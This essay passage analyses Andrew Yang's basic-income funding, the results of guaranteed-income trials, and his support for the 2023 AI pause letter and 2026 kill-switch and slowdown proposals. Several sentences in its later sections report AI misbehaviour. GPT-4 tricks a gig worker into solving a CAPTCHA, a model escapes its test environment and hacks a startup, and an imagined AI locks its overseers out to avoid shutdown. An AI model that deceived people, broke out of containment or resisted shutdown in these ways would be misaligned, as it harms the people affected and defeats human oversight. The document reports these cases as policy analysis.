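Pomerleau expects the VAT to raise more than Yang does, partly because he assumes that it covers everything people buy. Their estimates of how growth would affect the plan's funding differ by about $1 trillion. Pomerleau expects the new taxes to make work less rewarding, which would shrink the economy by 3 percent. Even assuming no effect on growth, a gap of $1.36 trillion remains.

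They also differ by about $400 billion on benefits. For each person who must choose between existing benefits and the dividend, the government saves either the benefits that person gives up or the $12,000 they don't claim, whichever is smaller. Yang's campaign started from the $500 billion to $600 billion that the country spends on "welfare programs, food stamps, disability and the like", but it also promised that people could collect disability insurance along with the dividend, so the government would save nothing on disability insurance.

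Pomerleau's balanced version pays $750 a month and needs a VAT of 22 percent. The Tax Foundation's newer *Introduce a 10 Percent Value-Added Tax* estimates that a 10 percent VAT would raise $16.3 trillion over ten years, or about $13 trillion after allowing for a smaller economy. Paying 236 million people $12,000 a year over ten years would cost $28.3 trillion.

The economists Jacobson consulted were divided. Steve Fazzari of Washington University put the cost at about 10 percent of GDP, or 3.3 percent after the VAT and the welfare savings. Yang's figures leave a net cost closer to 6 percent, mostly because the full $2.52 trillion was nearer 12 percent of GDP than 10. Bryan Caplan of George Mason University expected "a large fall in work effort" and objected to paying people who don't need the money. "No sensible philanthropist would spend money so indiscriminately," he said. Yang replies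 that a rich person would pay more in VAT than they receive from the dividend. That answers the objection about waste, since money that is taxed back costs the country little, but the government still has to set tax rates high enough to collect it.

### Two households

Whether a person gains depends on the benefits they give up, how much they spend on taxed goods, and how much of the tax sellers add to prices.

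yearly gain = $12,000 − benefits given up − (10% × share of the tax passed on × taxed spending)

If prices rise by the full tax, an adult who gives up no benefits breaks even at $120,000 of taxed spending a year, where the 10% tax equals the $12,000 dividend. Few people spend that much, and a couple could spend twice as much before losing money. In Pomerleau's balanced version, the break-even point falls to about $41,000 because the payment is smaller and the tax is more than twice as high.

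Someone who gives up $900 a month in benefits for the dividend gains $100 a month, or $1,200 a year. If this person spends $20,000 a year and everything they buy carries the tax, the VAT costs them $2,000, for a net loss of $800. Keeping the benefits and refusing the dividend would be worse, since they would still pay the $2,000 but have no extra income to offset it.

Yang's campaign answered that groceries, clothing and other staples would be exempt, and that competition would stop sellers from passing on the whole tax. If 40 percent of the person's spending were exempt, the VAT would cost $1,200 and cancel the gain. If half were exempt, the person would come out $200 ahead. Exemptions protect the poor but reduce revenue, and Pomerleau's $952 billion estimate is for a VAT with no exemptions. Santens says Yang suggested raising benefits for people who keep their old ones, to cover the higher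 prices. That would add to the plan's cost.

This second person is worse off than most. Someone who gives up $583 a month, the combined benefit in another of Santens's examples, would gain about $5,000 a year before tax and could spend $50,000 before the tax cancelled that gain. Santens cites an analysis by the UBI Center, a research group, in which 86 percent of people come out ahead and the number of households in poverty falls by 74 percent. A fall in poverty is believable, since poor people spend far less than $120,000 a year. The 86 percent figure is less impressive if Pomerleau is right about the shortfall, because a plan that pays out much more than it collects can make nearly everyone better off until someone has to cover the debt.

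### What happened when people got the money

The closest American test of Yang's payment began in 2020, after his campaign ended. OpenResearch, a non-profit research group, gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois, aged 21 to 40 when they joined. It gave another 2,000 people $50 a month for comparison and chose who got which amount by lottery.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), by Eva Vivalt and colleagues, found that people who got $1,000 were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labor force than the $50 group and worked about 1.3 hours a week less. Excluding the payments, their yearly income was about $1,500 lower. They were still roughly $9,900 a year better off, because they received $11,400 more in payments than the comparison group. They spent most of the freed time on leisure and did not end up in better jobs.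 The drop in work was much smaller than the collapse Caplan feared, but it contradicts the campaign's claim that only new mothers and students work less when they get cash, and the Roosevelt model's assumption that nobody does.

The health results were weaker than Yang's supporters hoped. In *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024), Sarah Miller and colleagues found that stress and food security improved in the first year, but then the improvement faded. Blood tests and surveys showed no gain in physical health. Recipients used hospitals and emergency rooms more, and their medical spending rose by about $20 a month. More care may be good for people who had been going without it, but Yang had budgeted for fewer emergency visits. His campaign had cited a 1970s experiment in Dauphin, Manitoba, in which hospitalizations fell by 8.5 percent. That experiment topped up low incomes and reduced the payment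 as earnings rose, so it was not a universal basic income either.

Humanity Forward, the non-profit Yang started after leaving the race, helped fund a much smaller pilot in Hudson, New York, that began in 2020 by giving 25 residents $500 a month for five years. In its early results, employment among them rose from 29 to 63 percent. That is a difference of about eight people, and the payments started during the pandemic, when many people who had lost work were about to find it again. The cash did not stop these residents from taking jobs, but the results can't establish whether it helped them find work.

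Before these trials, Yang relied on evidence from older programs, such as Alaska's dividend and the casino profits that the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians shares among its members. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, reviewed these programs and found "either no effect on labor market supply or a slight reduction". The OpenResearch result is at the less favorable end of that range.

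All of this evidence concerns people who got money while the economy around them stayed much the same. In a trial, outside funders pay and prices don't move. A national dividend would come with a tax on nearly every purchase, and landlords and employers would know that all their tenants and workers had an extra $1,000. Jain Family Institute's *A critical review of macroeconomic models for guaranteed income* (2021) explains that payments on this scale could change wages, prices and interest rates even for people who receive nothing. *The macroeconomic effects of a UBI*, a review of the research, notes that most methods of studying basic income have trouble capturing these effects. Economists therefore use models, which produce conflicting results.

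None of these trials took place during the kind of job loss Yang predicts, either. Most participants in Texas and Illinois had jobs, so they could work a little less, and they knew the payments would end. A 50-year-old whose occupation has disappeared has no hours to cut. For that person, $1,000 a month might prevent an eviction, but it would replace less than a third of the $40,000 wage Yang gives for truckers.

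### Yang's changes in 2026

Yang now says that people may need about $2,000 a month. Paying that to 210 million adults would cost $5 trillion a year, about as much as the federal government collected from all sources in 2025. He has also suggested that rich donors may start paying people before the government does. Donors can act without Congress, but $1 billion would pay only about 83,000 people $12,000 each for one year, which is enough for a large trial or for relief in one city.

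In August 2026 Yang proposed $15,000 for families, which Scripps News' *Andrew Yang proposes $15K for families as AI transforms US economy* (2026) linked to his warnings about AI. The amount is smaller than the $24,000 a year a couple would have received under the Freedom Dividend, but one $15,000 payment to each of the country's roughly 130 million households would still cost nearly $2 trillion.

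The larger change is in whom he would tax. "We should actually try to stop taxing labor," he said on CNBC in March (Angelo, 2026, *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it's time to 'stop taxing labor'*). He reasons that a tax discourages whatever it falls on, so a country worried about jobs should not tax employment while leaving the technology that replaces workers untaxed.

Individual income taxes raised $2.6 trillion in 2025, more than half of federal revenue. An AI tax would have to replace most of that before it paid for any dividend. Yang says companies are on course to spend $1 trillion on AI, which is well under half of what the income tax raised. In VladTV's *Andrew Yang*, he makes a more limited proposal, that the bottom half of Americans should pay no income tax. This would cost far less, because people earning $100,000 or less paid about 15 percent of the income tax, or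 $390 billion, and the bottom half paid only part of that.

An AI tax also has to be based on something measurable. Zak Kidd, who runs an AI company and is promoting a different tax, told Angelo that it gets harder to say where the AI's work stops and a person's begins. He would tax the tasks of humanoid robots, such as a $2-an-hour machine that replaces a $28-an-hour hotel housekeeper. A token tax avoids having to decide who did the work. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process, and AI companies already count them for billing. But the tax per token would be the same whether the software replaced a clerk or helped a nurse, and a company running a model on its own computers might have no sale to tax.

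gentic.news' *Andrew Yang Proposes Taxing AI Agents Instead of Human Labor* reports another objection, that software businesses can move abroad. This is a serious problem for a tax based on where companies operate, but a smaller one for a tax on what Americans buy, such as Yang's old VAT, which also applied to imports. That VAT let businesses deduct the tax on their supplies, so it would not have discouraged them from using AI, whereas Yang's 2026 proposal is partly meant to do so.

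Several politicians now want to draw on AI profits, though few would spend the money as Yang would. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Mark Kelly that would use taxes on technology companies to address job losses. Senator Bernie Sanders would give the public half of the largest AI companies. McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, reports that this $7 trillion fund would pay each American about $1,000 a year. The fund is closer to Alaska's model than Yang's plan was, but even at that size it would pay only a twelfth of the Freedom Dividend. The law professors Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, argue instead that a tax is the best way to make the public a co-owner of AI.

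### A guaranteed job instead

The main alternative to Yang's remedy is a government offer of work to anyone who wants it. Fazzari leaned toward this in 2019, when he told Jacobson that the American Dream is more about earning a living than receiving a grant, and that a jobs program carries less risk of inflation because it raises output as well as spending. A bill introduced in 2026 would combine the idea with an AI tax. Osmonbekov reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026) that if AI causes mass unemployment, revenue from a token tax would pay for work in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

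A job guarantee costs less than the Freedom Dividend because it pays only those who take the jobs. If AI eliminated 14 million white-collar jobs, the low end of Yang's forecast, hiring all those workers at $30,000 a year would cost $420 billion in wages, a sixth of the dividend's price. Supervisors and materials would add to that. A job guarantee would also give people the structure that Yang says they lose along with a job, which he had proposed digital social credits to address.

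Yang's objection is practical. "What are the jobs? Who manages you?" he asked at the October 2019 debate, adding that most Americans don't want to work for the federal government. A former accountant may be no better at caring for the elderly than a former trucker was at programming, and a parent at home with a small child would still earn nothing. These are real weaknesses, but Yang has to weigh them against a weakness of his own plan, which would send most of its money to people who still have jobs. Litan, in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, proposes another alternative, which is to insure workers against being displaced by AI. This would send money to the people Yang worries about most, but it wouldn't cover the engineer whom nobody hired, because he hasn't lost a job.

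## Yang's support for pausing advanced AI

In 2018 Yang wanted to compensate people for automation without slowing it down. In March 2023 he signed "Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published the letter on March 22, and more than 50,000 people signed it within two months.

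The request covered only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. The Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that companies could keep selling their existing systems and continue their other AI research. During the pause, the companies and independent experts were to write shared safety rules for outside auditors to enforce. If the companies did not quickly agree to pause, governments were to "step in and institute a moratorium" (quoted in Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*).

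Yang had no part in wording the letter, which the institute's staff wrote after consulting a few AI experts and heads of non-profits. The other signatories learned of it only when the institute asked them to sign. His interviews are therefore a better guide to his reasons than the letter.

### Yang's reasons

Yang explained his support for a pause in two interviews in April 2023. In Fox Business' *Former presidential candidate warns AI could ‘destroy us’*, he argued that AI companies are in a race, that each has an incentive to go as fast as possible, and that bad things are likely to result. This applies the argument of his book to the companies that build the technology, since a laboratory that stops to check its work loses ground to its competitors.

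Yang also thought that companies were using AI without understanding it. In *‘You can’t trust A.I.’* (Vanham, 2023), he warned against trusting AI because even its developers sometimes can't explain how a system reached its answer. He advised companies to tell customers where they were using AI and ask them to report anything that looked wrong.

His third complaint was about the government, which he told Fox Business was "decades behind this curve". He wanted a public body dedicated to AI, with staff who understood its different uses, because he expected large benefits as well as dangers. His example of a benefit was a company using AI to help Alzheimer's patients.

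In the same interview he said that AI could advance civilization but could also "destroy us at the high end". An older policy page of his, which a forum user reposted as *Andrew Yang Policy on REGULATE AI AND OTHER EMERGING TECHNOLOGIES*, was more guarded. It mentions the destruction of humanity as a possibility if Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk "are to be believed". By 2023 Yang was giving the warning himself, but his examples were milder. When a friend asked him for the worst possible outcome, he listed mass identity theft, callers who imitate the voices of people's relatives, and unwarranted military conflict, the only one of the three that could kill people on a large scale.

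### What a pause could have changed

The pause would have applied to future models, but many of the harms Yang described, most clearly job losses, could come from models already on sale. He told Vanham that GPT-4 could replace 2 million American call center workers once companies had connected it to their products and services. Companies could have kept doing that throughout the pause. He expected the next version, GPT-5, to make "a non-trivial amount of employment obsolete", and a pause might have delayed that. But a delay helps workers only if somebody uses it to prepare, and Yang's own remedy was a basic income, which Congress would have had to pass and fund within six months.

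A halt to training larger models would also have done little to stop people from using existing AI for fraud and disinformation. Mollman reported in March 2023 that phone scammers were already cloning voices to convince people that a relative urgently needed money. In early 2024, while campaigning for the Democratic presidential candidate Dean Phillips, Yang told Fox News about a robocall in Joe Biden's voice that discouraged people from voting, and about fake pictures of terrorist attacks that had moved the stock market. A halt would not have stopped armed forces from using the AI they already had, either.

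The pause was much better suited to Yang's most extreme fear, that people would lose control of AI. They can't lose control of a system before it is built, and if developers can't explain GPT-4, it makes sense to study it before training a stronger model.

It is doubtful, though, that anyone could have achieved much in six months. The institute's staff pointed to the biologists who halted experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) until a 1975 conference at Asilomar agreed on rules. That example shows that scientists can stop voluntarily, but most of those biologists were academics, with no investors or rival products to worry about. The staff admitted that the coordination they wanted among companies and governments would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but they hoped the pause would create the political will for it.

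### The objections

The best-known objection to the pause was that China would gain from it. ITIF's *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is ‘Dangerous’* reports this warning from the Center for Data Innovation, an industry group whose backers include Google. The institute's staff replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody wins by building a system they may not be able to control. Their point about timing holds for a pause that ends on schedule, but they expected the safety work to take longer than six months. Companies would have had to either resume training before the safeguards were ready or wait and give Chinese developers more time.

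Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads the institute, gave Albergotti (2023) a better answer in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*. He argued that China's leaders have their own reasons to restrain AI, because they fear a Chinese company could build something powerful enough to overthrow them. They had already cracked down on their technology companies harder than the United States had. If he is right, an agreement with China is possible, which is a reason to negotiate one but not to pause before China accepts it.

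The center's director, Daniel Castro, also said that the signatories had no evidence of an unprecedented threat to human existence. The institute's staff did have some evidence of danger. In 2022 researchers had shown that a drug-design model could design biochemical weapons, and testers had prompted GPT-4 into tricking a gig worker into solving a puzzle meant to keep bots out of websites. Castro's objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a then-unreleased OpenAI model, escaped its isolated test environment in July 2026 and hacked a technology startup. The incident was far from threatening human existence, but it is a clear case of a developer losing control of a system.

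Critics also asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The staff suggested measuring the computation used to train a model. Tegmark thought governments could police a limit on computation, because few companies can supply the necessary hardware and the data centers are large enough to detect from space. But he expected developers to learn to build equally capable systems with far less hardware. A fixed limit would then allow stronger models every year, which hardly matters over six months but would be a serious weakness in a long slowdown.

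Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, would not commit to a pause. According to Mollman, he reasoned that stopping his own engineers would mean little if other companies carried on, and he saw no effective way to pause without governments. The institute's staff believed that the companies would privately like to pause, and that a joint public promise would relieve the pressure on each of them.

Yang's view of business supports Pichai on this point. He told Vanham that companies exist to meet their goals and create shareholder value, that they were "almost bound" to replace workers with AI, and that in an ideal world the government would be responsible for safeguards. If so, there is little reason to expect the same companies to stop training voluntarily. The letter's fallback, a government moratorium, fits his reasoning better than its main request for a voluntary pause.

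Other critics thought the letter distracted from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination and misinformation. The staff answered that people can work on both, and cited their own support for the European Union's AI Act. The criticism is unfair to Yang, because fraud and lost jobs were among his main worries, but the remedy he endorsed did little about them.

### What the letter achieved

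No laboratory paused because of the letter. In *Why They're Worried*, a paper for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line".

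These signatories shared an unease about the speed of development, including how quickly it might displace workers. They hoped to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, push regulators to act and get the public's attention. Only about a quarter of the people contacted took part, and Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that the sample is small and biased. Since it consists of academics and people in industry, it can't show why a politician signed. Still, Yang's stated aim was similar. According to Vanham, he wanted the six months for "meaningful conversations" about AI's impact.

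Tegmark told Albergotti in September 2023 that he had never expected an immediate pause. He had wanted to make it respectable to ask whether AI development should slow down, and he was "overwhelmed by the success of the letter" in starting that conversation. He cited Senate hearings and a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. But he was judging his own campaign, and ChatGPT's popularity would probably have brought politicians to the subject anyway. Peter Reiner, one of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, believed that companies had slowed down a little, but he admitted that nobody could know. Albergotti observed that companies had only adopted AI faster.

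### Yang's proposals in 2026

In September 2026 Yang called for a kill switch, liability rules and waiting periods for companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems at a given time. On the *Triggernometry* podcast in November, he urged the United States and China to slow AI development and cooperate on its risks, as International Business Times reported. Most of these measures would require government action, whereas the 2023 letter had relied first on voluntary restraint by the companies.

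| Measure | Who would act | For how long | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (2023) | AI companies | At least six months | None, unless governments imposed a moratorium |
| Kill switch | Developers and the government | Permanently available for emergencies | Government orders |
| Liability rules | Courts | Permanently | Damages after harm |
| Waiting periods | Developers | Before each new model | A regulator, if the law required the wait |
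| Joint slowdown | The US and Chinese governments | As long as both agreed | Each government's laws, with checks on the other |
| Anthropic's delay (2026) | One company | At least six weeks | None |

A kill switch is a technical means of shutting down or slowing an AI system, together with the legal power to use it. Unlike the pause, it would apply to existing systems. Congress had a kill switch bill before Yang made his proposal. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the hacking incident, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

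*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, describes a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Developers would also have to report incidents and preserve the records. The secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order a slowdown or full shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm. The Future of Life Institute's national security lead endorsed the bill. Lieu's office pointed out that developers were still not required to maintain a way of intervening. That was more than three years after the pause letter, so lack of time does not seem to have been the main obstacle to regulation.

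The government had already found another way to take AI models offline. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department issued an export-control order that led to the shutdown of Anthropic's two most powerful models, because officials thought the models' safeguards were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. Lieu argues that the episode supports his bill because officials had to improvise with a trade law that offered "no graduated options". The episode also suggests that much of what the bill would add is procedure: defined steps, reporting duties and a named official in charge.

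Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that lawmakers' proposals leave it unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. The Lieu and Moran bill does name the official who would use it. Deciding what to turn off is harder, because thousands of businesses may depend on the same model. A kill switch also works only while people can still access the machines. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill, begins with an imagined AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it.

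Liability rules have the opposite problem from a pause, because they take effect after the damage. Albergotti raised this with Tegmark, who had proposed such rules in 2023. Tegmark agreed that a lawsuit would come too late to prevent human extinction, but he expected many smaller disasters first and thought paying for those would teach companies to be careful. Liability could therefore help with some of the fraud that worries Yang, but it would not help a call center worker replaced by software that works as intended.

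Waiting periods are closest to the original pause, but they would recur with each new model. Anthropic is trying a voluntary version. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. He also said that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend).

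This delay resembles what the letter's signatories wanted, but it involves only one company and may last only about a quarter as long. Amodei said no incident had prompted it, and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If that is roughly right, it supports Pichai's point about pausing alone.

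Yang's proposal for a joint slowdown addresses both that problem and the objection about China, because neither country would have to stop while the other continued. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that Amodei similarly would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China. He put the chances of this at "very low" but added that "we should try", according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating Cold War nuclear arms treaties. Inspectors would have to verify what happens inside data centers, and Tegmark's point about shrinking hardware needs suggests this will get harder.

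The American government has shown little interest in a slowdown. When Amodei published an essay in September urging the leading companies to slow down, President Trump rejected calls for more oversight (PBS News, *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls*, 2026). But *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would propose a joint warning system for AI incidents with China. The system could alert each country to the other's accidents, but it would not require either to slow down.
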